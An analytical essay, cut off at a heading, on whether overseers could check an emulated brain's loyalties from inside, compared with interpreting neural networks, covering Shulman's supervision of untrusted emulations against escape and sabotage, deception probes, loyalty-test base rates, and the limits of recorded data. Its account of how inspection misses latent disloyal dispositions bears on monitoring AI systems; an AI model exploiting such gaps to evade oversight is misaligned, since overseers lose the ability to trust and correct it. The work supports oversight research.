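# Checking an emulated brain's intentions from the inside, compared with interpreting artificial neural networks

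## The claim that an emulated mind could be checked from inside

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a mind in software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to build a computer model that reproduces its internal causal dynamics, so that the model thinks and acts as that brain would, and for the same reasons. Nobody has built one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, mapped out the scanning and computing it would take, and Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, inferred from their estimates that a human emulation might be feasible by mid-century. An emulation of a capable person could do almost any mental job, and its owner could copy it like any other file. Whoever ran it would need a way to know whether to trust it.

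Brain cells called neurons signal to each other with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second, which they pass across junctions called synapses. The strength of a synapse, called its weight, determines how much a spike from one neuron pushes the next towards or away from firing. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post divides making an emulation into two jobs, scanning and functionalization. Scanning recovers the wiring of the individual brain, including the weights. Functionalization is the hard problem of working out the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and by which the weights change over minutes, hours and days.

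Artificial neural networks borrow this vocabulary but little of the biology. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight that determines how much one unit's activation contributes to another's. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, and no engineer decides what any individual weight is for. The large language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does from its weights and activations. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, in the activations. Neuroscientists use a similar tool, the decoder, a model that infers from brain activity what a person perceives, thinks or intends. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, places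 interpretability under "assurance", the work of verifying that a system does what its makers intended.

An overseer is whoever has to judge whether an emulation or a neural network deserves trust. Overseers would like read access, which is the ability to read every variable of a running system exactly, without disturbing it. Researchers who hold a network's weights already have this access, but no one has it to a living brain. An emulation would provide it because an emulation is a program. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes such models as especially attractive for science because they would be as easy to manipulate as any computational model while keeping the realism of actual neural tissue. Overseers would therefore have roughly equal access to emulations and networks, and the disagreement is over what they could learn from it.

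### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman made the claim in about one sentence of a 2010 paper. Shulman, a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was mainly writing about superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted to advance the group's aims. He argued that such groups would be very productive because an owner could save an emulation at its sharpest, run copies of it for an hour's work and then delete them. The same procedure could supply workers whose motives could be trusted. Every copy would start with the saved emulation's motives, loyalties and dispositions, so overseers could get a clear picture of those loyalties through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and "direct observation of their emulation software".

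Experience changes people, and the values of copies that lived through different weeks would drift apart. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time, with its consent, and starting a fresh one from the tested state. This drift matters more for an emulation than for a language model. According to the 2026 post, training and running are separate phases in an artificial network, but a brain keeps changing its weights as it works. An inspection of an emulation's weights therefore starts to go out of date as soon as the emulation resumes work.

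The check would matter a great deal, because overseers who misjudged one emulation would also misjudge every copy of it. Shulman imagines one saved state copied billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with joint teams of copies enforcing treaties between states. He allows that the outcome could be a well-defended liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

Two of the three methods on Shulman's list, the psychological tests and the staged situations, work by watching behaviour. Employers and intelligence services do the same with ordinary people, though they have no spare copies to test. Only the third method, direct observation of the software, involves looking inside, and the idea entered the literature without a procedure for doing it. Shulman doesn't say which variables the overseer should look at or what would distinguish a loyal pattern from a disloyal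 one. The omission is understandable, since the paper is seven pages long and about something else.

Two years later, in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered a harder case, in which the first useful emulations might not be faithful copies of anybody. They might loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had altered bit by bit, often in novel ways, to make them perform better. A company or state that held out for something more trustworthy would fall behind its rivals, and the longer the wait, the likelier someone would deploy the untrustworthy kind. Shulman suggested having the untrusted emulations do the research needed to build good ones, with humans supervising so that they could neither escape nor sabotage the project. Supervision slows everything down to the pace of the supervisors, but Shulman discussed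 tools for it and argued that large speedups would survive. The overseer in this case must inspect a mind that no one has ever met, so familiarity with human beings is a much weaker guide than in the 2010 case, where the overseer confirms the character of a real, carefully chosen person.

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Anna Salamon, who worked on these ideas with Shulman, proposed using existing knowledge of human psychology to choose whom to emulate (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the range of mental work that people do). She also reported an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The poll is evidence that the view was common among those participants at an enthusiasts' conference, but of little else. In a talk, *Whole Brain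 Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". But she also said that an emulation would find it hard to improve itself piece by piece because the brain looks a lot like spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can follow it. An overseer trying to read the emulation would have the same difficulty understanding it.

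### Bostrom's reasons

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers three possible safety benefits of emulation over AI, which Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 27* (2015) sets out along with their difficulties. First, people would understand the performance of emulations better than that of AI, but they would have less idea how modified emulations would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. Second, emulations would inherit human values, but keeping a person's values might take a more faithful copy than doing a person's job does, and humans are often not very nice. Third, emulations might bring a slower take-off, meaning a more gradual climb to superhuman ability, which could leave more time for control but could also leave many competing powers. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition to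 machine intelligence, but that the balance becomes unclear once one adds a second transition, from emulations to AI.

None of Bostrom's reasons involves reading an emulation's variables. "Better understood" here means that people already know roughly how people behave. This knowledge of human minds in general tells an overseer what to expect before any test, while inspection would supply evidence about one individual. The two can support each other, but accepting Bostrom's reasons doesn't commit someone to Shulman's, or vice versa.

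Mineault and colleagues are warier of the human brain as a starting point. They write that a naive copy would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and that choosing an exemplary person to copy would not solve the problem, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. They also suggest that advances in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms, might one day help people understand and steer detailed models of whole brains, "though this remains speculative". If so, at least some of the tools for inspecting an emulation would come from researchers who had learned to interpret artificial networks.

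### The case that networks are the easier ones to see into

The 2026 LessWrong post explicitly makes the contrary claim. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* index lists the author as djbinder, who is almost certainly Damon Binder, a senior biosecurity researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The account's biography and MATS's *Damon Binder (Strategy and Forecasting)*, a page for prospective research fellows, both list a doctorate in physics followed by work at the Future of Humanity Institute.

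Binder's general thesis is that emulations will arrive too late and cost too much to affect the arrival of advanced AI. In a short passage on trust, Binder writes that people have "much greater visibility into the internal states of LLMs" (large language models) and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. Binder does not find it obvious that humans are as trustworthy as an AI system with that much work behind it, and finds it even less obvious that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

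Binder worries more about an imperfect emulation, because small chemical changes alter a person. Common antidepressants shift emotional processing, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. If the engineers got the rules for changing weights slightly wrong, the emulation would probably still be coherent, but it might differ from the original as someone does after long exposure to a drug. Binder thinks it quite possible that uploading a person would produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane". This undercuts the argument from known human character and makes inspection more necessary, because the overseer could no longer assume that the emulation wants what the original wanted.

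Binder asserts the claim about visibility in half a sentence, without evidence. It is clearly true in 2026, since researchers examine language models every day and there are no emulations to examine. As a forecast, it is wrong if visibility means access, because an overseer could read an emulation's variables as exactly as a network's. Binder may well be right, though, if visibility means understanding. The remark about effort is the stronger part of the argument, because by the time anyone runs an emulation, interpretability researchers will have had years of practice on networks and perhaps none on brains at that level of detail. Some of that practice might carry over, as Mineault and colleagues hope. Binder is doubtful about enhanced emulations in particular, and expects changes to them to be harder to interpret than a synthetic system whose architecture the engineers control.

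### What an overseer might want to know

Shulman wrote about loyalties in 2010 and about escape and sabotage in 2012. Checking an emulation's loyalties is different from checking whether it intends to escape or commit sabotage, and much of the confusion in arguments about mind-reading comes from treating the two as the same.

| Target | Question | The payments clerk | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
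| Present content | What is the mind representing now? | It is thinking about an unguarded account | Current activity |
| Occurrent intention | What plan is it representing now? | It plans to empty the account tonight | Current activity, in whatever marks a plan off from a fantasy or a fear |
| Disposition | What would it do if certain circumstances arose? | It would steal if it believed the logs were off | Mostly in the weights, whether or not it is thinking about theft |
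| Future conduct | What will it in fact do? | It steals within the year | Partly in the clerk, partly in what happens to the clerk |

Even if a decoder could read the content of an emulated mind's present thoughts perfectly, the overseer could still be unable to tell what the mind intends. An honest clerk also thinks about unguarded accounts, and a good one may do so more often than a thief, because preventing theft is part of the job. Remembering, dreading, imagining and planning a fraud all involve mostly the same content. To tell whether the clerk is planning one, the overseer must also decode the clerk's attitude to that content.

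Reading intentions would not reveal dispositions either. At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they would do in unusual circumstances, and some of it has never occurred to them. Suppose a clerk would steal if the logs were off but has never considered that they might be. The clerk has no plan for a decoder to find and could sincerely deny having one. An overseer who finds no disloyal intention in a thousand snapshots of the clerk's brain activity has learned only that the clerk was not plotting at those moments. To learn the disposition, the overseer would have to create the circumstances or a convincing imitation of them, or work out from the weights what the system would do in them. The loyalties Shulman discusses are dispositions, so they are harder to read than intentions.

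A disposition also does not determine conduct. The logs may never be switched off, and if they are, the clerk may be tired or afraid, or may have come to like the bank. Over months the weights change, and the disposition may change with them. Shulman wanted to prevent this drift by deletion. Behaviour can also be predicted without any insight into the mind. An insurer can forecast accident rates from age and postcode without knowing what any driver intends. So when a measure of a brain or a network predicts behaviour, that does not by itself show that anyone has read an intention. The measure may have picked up a correlate that stops working when conditions change, and the conditions an overseer fears most have usually not occurred yet.

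### Measuring a test of loyalty

A single accuracy figure for a loyalty test will mislead an overseer, whether the agents tested are emulations or networks. If 10 of 1,000 agents are disloyal, the base rate, meaning the share of disloyal agents before any testing, is 1%. A test that catches 9 of the 10 has a hit rate of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 loyal agents, which is its false alarm rate, that adds about 50 agents. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged agents, or about 15%, are then disloyal.

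With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the disloyal share of the flagged agents is hb / (hb + f(1 − b)). This share depends heavily on the base rate. With the same test, it would be about 95% if half the pool were disloyal, but less than 2% if one agent in a thousand were. For even half of the flagged agents in the original pool to be disloyal, the test would need a false alarm rate below 1%. A pass is more useful to the overseer. Of the 941 or so agents that the test clears, one is disloyal, so a pass lowers the chance of disloyalty from 1% to about 0.1%.

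Most tests produce a score, and the overseer chooses the threshold above which to flag an agent. Lowering the threshold catches more disloyal agents but also flags more loyal ones. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen disloyal agent scores higher than a randomly chosen loyal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the test in the example gave only a yes or a no, and ties counted as half, it would have a high AUC of 0.925, even though more than five in six of the agents it flags are loyal. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not measure what share of the flagged agents are loyal.

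Nobody knows the base rate of disloyalty among emulations, since there are none. Choosing carefully whom to scan, as Salamon proposed, would presumably lower it, and a lower base rate makes a pass more reassuring and an alarm less believable. Fresh copies of one saved state either all have the disloyal disposition or all lack it, and giving them the same test in the same conditions mostly repeats the same result. So if the original is disloyal, a test with a 90% hit rate has a one in ten chance of letting through all of a thousand copies, rather than letting through a hundred of them.

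## What could be recorded from an emulated brain

An overseer with read access to an emulation can read only the variables its builders chose to model. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap considered eleven levels of detail, as Linssen and Koene (2025) recount in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. The levels range from a single equation for a whole population of neurons to a model that tracks individual molecules. More detail should make an emulation more faithful and would give the overseer more to read, but a more detailed emulation needs more data to build and more computing to run, and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough.

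### From spikes to molecules

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, survey the models that builders could use. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one changing variable, the membrane voltage V, which is the electrical difference between the inside and the outside of the cell. Incoming current I moves the voltage, which then leaks back towards its resting value:

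τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, input current raises a neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the membrane's resistance, and the voltage leaks away at a rate set by a time constant. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. An overseer of an emulation built this way could read every spike and voltage, but not the chemistry inside the cell, which the model leaves out. The Hodgkin–Huxley model has at least four variables per neuron, because it also tracks how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. Builders can also divide a neuron into compartments with separate voltages, since its branches do some computing.

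A model synapse may have only a fixed weight. The more detailed Tsodyks–Markram model adds a store of transmitter that runs down with use and soon recovers. Lasting changes need a further rule, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, under which a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens when they fire in the opposite order.

Most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond to their inputs. The molecular state that governs learning includes the number of receptors at each synapse, the chemical tags that switch proteins on and off, and the activity of genes. A simulation of individual atoms can cover a few microseconds at most, while learning takes minutes to days, so a practical emulation would replace most of this chemistry with summary rules. The overseer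 could read the numbers these rules use but not the state of individual molecules, which the emulation would not simulate.

Very little of this can be recorded in a living person. During brain surgery, researchers have used Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, to record as many as 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes, or about one in every 860 million neurons in the brain. Implanted electrode arrays last for years but usually pick up fewer than 150 separate neurons. Neuralink's newer implant has 1,024 electrodes. Researchers can measure the voltage inside a human neuron only in a slice of tissue that a surgeon has removed. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but it measures slow changes in blood flow, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think the trade-off between coverage and resolution is fundamental. If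 so, no one will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron, and an emulation would give overseers data they could never collect from the person it copies.

### How much data there would be

Most of an emulation's data would describe synapses. If each of the 170 trillion synapses needs three four-byte variables and a four-byte address for the neuron it connects to, the synapses would take up 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). The 86 billion neurons, with five compartments each and four variables per compartment, would add only about 7 terabytes, or a quarter of one percent. Variables for long-term learning would roughly double the synaptic data, and Damon Binder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes. The synapse count is uncertain, since published estimates for the whole brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

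A conventional simulation updates its whole state every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Logging a 4-petabyte state at every step would produce 40 exabytes a second (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16,000 exabytes for the world's digital storage in 2025. The log would fill that in under seven minutes, so overseers would have to choose what to keep.

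| Variable | Data rate for the whole emulated brain | What researchers can record in a living human |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 0.7 terabytes a second, at one spike per neuron per second and 8 bytes per spike | About 100 neurons at once in surgery; up to a few hundred with implants |
| Membrane voltage | 3.4 petabytes a second, at 4 bytes per neuron every 0.1 ms | Nothing inside cells, except in removed tissue |
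| Synaptic weights | 0.2 terabytes a second, at 4 bytes per synapse once an hour | Nothing; microscopes can measure synapse size in dead tissue |
| Neuromodulators | Depends on the model | A few chemicals, at a few sites or averaged over a region |
| Molecular state | Depends on the model | Nothing at individual synapses |
| The full 4-petabyte state | 40 exabytes a second | Nothing comparable |

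The figure for spikes depends on how often neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in the human cortex and hippocampus, so the assumed rate of one a second is plausible but towards the low end. At four a second, the log would take up 2.8 terabytes a second. These averages come mostly from surgical patients and leave out the cerebellum, which has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Even if the true rate were ten times higher than assumed, spikes would take less than a five-millionth of the space needed to log everything.

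A language model produces far less data. A model with 100 layers that passes 16,000 numbers from each layer to the next, at two bytes per number, produces about 3 megabytes of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). The total is several times larger if the overseer also keeps the intermediate results inside each layer. Without those results, a model running at 100 tokens a second produces 0.3 gigabytes a second, about 2,000 times less than the emulation's spikes alone. The weights are fixed, so they add nothing to the log. Judged only by the quantity of data, the network would be much easier to check, but whether either record can be understood is a separate problem.

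### Saving states and running them again

Overseers can decide later what else they want to see, because a digital program that starts from the same state, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, goes through the same steps again. They could save the full state now and then, log everything that enters the emulation from outside, and recompute the rest when they need it. Suppose money goes missing from the payments clerk's accounts on a Thursday afternoon. The overseer loads the state saved at noon that day, replays the hours before the transfer, and records every voltage in the regions that look relevant. If those are the wrong regions, the overseer can replay the afternoon and record others, and the clerk would have no memory of the earlier replays.

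One saved state takes up 4 petabytes, about as much as an hour and a half of recorded spikes. Saving a state every hour and logging spikes continuously would take about 155 petabytes a day for one emulation. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues note that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, processes over 500 petabytes a day. An overseer with less storage could save one state each morning, but replays would take longer.

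The replay has to be exact, and large computers don't guarantee that. When thousands of chips add up the same numbers in a different order, rounding can change the last digits of the result, and an emulated brain may amplify small differences until the second run no longer matches the first. Engineers can keep the order of the additions the same, though this usually slows the computation. Comparing the new spikes with the logged ones would show whether the replay had diverged. Analogue hardware, which some researchers favour for brain models because it could save power, would be worse for exact replay because its electrical noise differs from run to run.

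Replay also works for a language model and needs far fewer computing resources. If the weights are fixed, an overseer who keeps the text and the random numbers used to choose each token can recompute all the activations. In both cases, someone must first notice that a particular afternoon of the emulation's activity, or a particular conversation with the model, is worth re-examining.

### What it would cost to run

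The web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion arithmetic operations a second. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers, has over 5 petabytes of memory, so the model's state would fit. Moving the data is harder. Over the past two decades, the peak speed of processors has grown about threefold every two years, but the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years, so the processors would be idle much of the time.

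These estimates cover fairly simple models that leave out neuromodulators, the brain's non-neuronal cells and long-term learning. The 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and nobody has yet shown which level is sufficient. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, so an event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, could cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred or more. An overseer could still read an idle synapse by calculating how far its variables had decayed since the last spike.

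Binder's post estimates that running one emulation at about human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming event-driven simulation and including long-term learning. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a central estimate of $40,000. Asimov Press gives a similar figure of 20,000 graphics chips for a human brain made of the simplest neurons, and expects it to run slowly because of the time spent moving data. The agreement is weak confirmation, since Binder relied on the 2025 report, whose project lead wrote the Asimov Press essay. Replaying an hour at full speed to check it would cost as much as running it the first time, so at these prices an overseer could afford to replay suspicious episodes but hardly a whole working life.

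### Where emulation stands in late 2026

An overseer would find little to inspect in any existing model. According to the Asimov Press essay, a viable emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No model has all of these, mainly because there is too little biological data to set the models' parameters.

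The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have known its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, since 1986. Models of the worm in simulated bodies reproduce basic movements. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, has fixed synaptic weights and does not represent any individual worm. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in an immobilized worm and fewer than a third in one that can crawl freely, partly because the head swings too fast for the software to follow.

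Fruit fly emulation is further along in some ways. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome of the fly's full brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, to build a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, which agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. But most of the model's neurons were silent, and the model could not learn.

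In March 2026 Michael Andregg of the company Eon Systems announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company had connected this model to a simulated body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, does not repeat the figure and makes much more modest claims. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Simulated tastes and dust activate sensory neurons, and the team reads a small number of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Hand-chosen settings translate their activity into instructions such as turning or speeding up, and controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The model's visual neurons respond to the scene but have little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning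 are largely missing. The company warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading such a demonstration can be. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs and the combination is biologically meaningless. An overseer who read every neuron in the worm brain would learn little about why the fly walked, because the skill came from the trained network. The same doubt applies to Eon's fly to the extent that its skill comes from its leg controllers. An overseer needs to know which part of a system produces a behaviour before deciding where to look for the motive.

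In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). The map contains about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026). Programmers soon had versions of it playing video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He examined the code behind these demonstrations and found that most do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. In the Beat Saber demonstration, the virtual fly had learned a single track of the game and made little use of what it saw.

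Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners have simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain synapse by synapse, so the simulation cannot be a copy of one particular mouse's cortex. The largest human model, from Fudan University in Shanghai, has 86 billion simplified neurons and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics chips. Its makers estimated the wiring from brain scans whose smallest unit was a cube 3 millimetres wide, so reading the model's variables would reveal almost nothing about anyone's intentions.

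In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. Rapid progress in AI could shorten these timelines, but much of the work is physical. Binder estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need six months at the very optimistic end, and more realistically over a year, because growing neurons and processing tissue take time, and a careful team would test the method on mice first.

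### Frozen weights and wrong learning rules

Most current brain models run with frozen weights, so their synapses keep the strengths they started with. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that such an emulation could not form new memories. Binder expects a frozen human emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer. Freezing would keep an inspection of the weights valid, but it would remove most of the reason for having the emulation, which could not remember instructions from earlier the same day. A working emulation therefore needs learning rules.

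Builders will find it hard to tell whether an emulation has the right learning rules. The microscopes that resolve individual synapses require dead tissue, so they cannot show the same synapses changing over several hours in an intact brain. Neurons in a dish are easier to study but may follow different rules from those in a brain. Even if an emulation's activity matches recordings, its learning rules may be wrong, because different sets of parameters can produce much the same activity. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced tests, measures how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish from the preceding 10. A model could do well on it and still have learning rules that produce errors over a month.

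Small errors in these rules could accumulate. Suppose a rule makes one class of synapses strengthen by 0.1% an hour more than it should, and nothing corrects the error. After eight hours these synapses would be less than 1% too strong, but after 1,000 hours they would be 2.7 times as strong as they should be. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because real brains have mechanisms that hold synapses within bounds and a good emulation would include them, though the builders might get the rules for those mechanisms wrong too. If the affected synapses were involved in fear or reward, the emulation's character could change without any obvious sign of damage.

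The scan can also introduce errors. Linssen and Koene cite the reconstruction of a fly larva's brain, in which manual checks suggested that the software had missed some synapses. If memories depend on synaptic connections, as many neuroscientists think, similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort the emulation's memories. Linssen and Koene propose testing emulations on a broad range of skills as well as on their neural activity. Such tests would catch large failures, but a person's loyalties might depend on memories that no skill test covers.

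Read access would show the overseer the emulation exactly as it is, but it would not solve the problem of the emulation diverging from the person scanned. The further it had diverged, the less the overseer could rely on that person's record of honest work, or on a decoder fitted to that person's brain while it was alive. Regularly deleting emulations and replacing them with new copies, as Shulman describes, would limit the errors that build up through learning, but every new copy would still contain the errors in the scan.

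## Why a complete record does not explain itself

Suppose the builders get everything right, and an overseer replays the payments clerk's Thursday afternoon with every neuron on display. The overseer then has an enormous table of numbers showing which neurons fired, when, and how strongly each affects the others. To learn whether the clerk was planning a theft, the overseer must also know what those numbers stand for. Many neuroscientists have hoped that enough data and good enough analysis would reveal this. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on a machine that they could record completely and that engineers already understood.

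### A chip recorded in full

The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari game console used an almost identical version. A group of enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, were connected. They used this wiring diagram to build a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as three behaviours of one animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and analysed the results with standard methods from neuroscience.

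They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. Each of these jobs belongs to a module made of simpler circuits, which are made of transistors. Many computer science students learn this as undergraduates.

| Method | Result | What remained unexplained or wrong |
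|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a value between clock ticks | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal how it computes |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some transistors are essential to only one game | These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that have no special connection with any game |
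| Plotting each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to particular brightnesses | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in real brains | The simple interactions behind the pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
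| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several true influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds results | One real influence missing in Pitfall, and a false one between two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses these signals to process information |

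An overseer could easily misread the effect of disabling part of a system. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in a processor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, while another 200 were needed by two games and another 186 by only one. A researcher who did not know the design might conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game. Similarly, silencing some of the clerk's neurons might stop the stealing because those neurons hold the motive, or just because they help the clerk do sums.

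Jonas and Kording found that the methods gave results surprisingly similar to those from real brains, but a far from satisfying understanding of the chip. They concluded that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, however much data they had, but left open whether other approaches could succeed.

### Searching without a hypothesis

One objection is that this is not a sensible way to study a chip. Jonas and Kording applied the methods without any hypothesis about the chip's design, and they call this use naive. A researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Controlling the code would also have let a researcher make the chip repeat the same sum, and disabling transistors would then have been much more informative. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already used a similar story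 to argue for theories of mechanism. Brown borrowed from an older joke in which biologists study radios by removing one transistor from each of a hundred sets and noting which sets buzz.

This is a good reply, and it gives the overseer of an emulation some hope, because psychology and anatomy supply plenty of hypotheses about brains and the overseer could choose the emulation's tasks. But it also implies that the record is not enough. Engineers know to look for an adder because engineers put it there, whereas nobody designed the clerk's brain and nobody knows what disloyalty would look like in it. Most of the field's analysis tools are also still similar to those of 2014, Mineault (2026) judges in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, which looks back at a decade of large brain-data projects.

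A chip is also an imperfect stand-in for a brain. The chip should be easier to understand because it has a few thousand identical parts and no randomness, although the brain's regions may be more specialized, which would make the brain easier to interpret. The game's program is stored in a cartridge outside the chip, whereas a person's memories and habits are stored in the synapses that do the brain's computing, so an overseer cannot study the machinery separately from what it has learned.

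### Systems with no short description

Better hypotheses would help little if there were no short explanation to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think this may be true of trained networks, and probably of brains. A programmer can define an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone with the weights can read every one, but in 2019 nobody could explain how the network told a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

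The argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have tried for centuries to reduce the board game Go to principles, and however many rules they write down, the missing ones still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely Go games at perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a rule that eliminated half of them would still leave about 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

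Recognizing objects seems to be more like Go. Researchers have shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but not readily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot interpret the shrunken versions either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the world itself, which is full of facts that no general principle would let anyone work out, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. An adult knows such facts about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Physicists can summarize a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each neuron may be different, with a history going back to the animal's birth.

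The instructions for growing a brain must be far shorter than a full description of one. Lillicrap and Kording note that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An emulation's synaptic weights, at four bytes each, would fill about 680 terabytes, some 900,000 times as much. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn instead of trying to explain the finished brain. This advice suits networks better than emulations. A network's developers have the training code and can keep the training data, but a brain scan yields the finished weights without a record of the experiences that shaped them.

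Lillicrap and Kording also describe what would prove them wrong. Someone might invent an intermediate language, more compact than a list of weights, in which a programmer could write a strong Go player or image recognizer without training it. Brains might be easier to understand than networks if they are strongly modular, if their responses are close to linear, or if they are so noisy that the fine detail cannot matter. An intelligence greater than ours might also understand what we can't.

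An overseer needs less than a full description, though. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model of one function, such as eye movement, can be useful, and a rough model of a person's loyalties might be too. But dispositions draw on knowledge of the world. A clerk who would steal if the logs were off has to recognize that they are off, perhaps from a colleague's remark or an unfamiliar error message. A short description could capture the temptation but omit most of the circumstances that would trigger it.

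### A worm whose wiring is known

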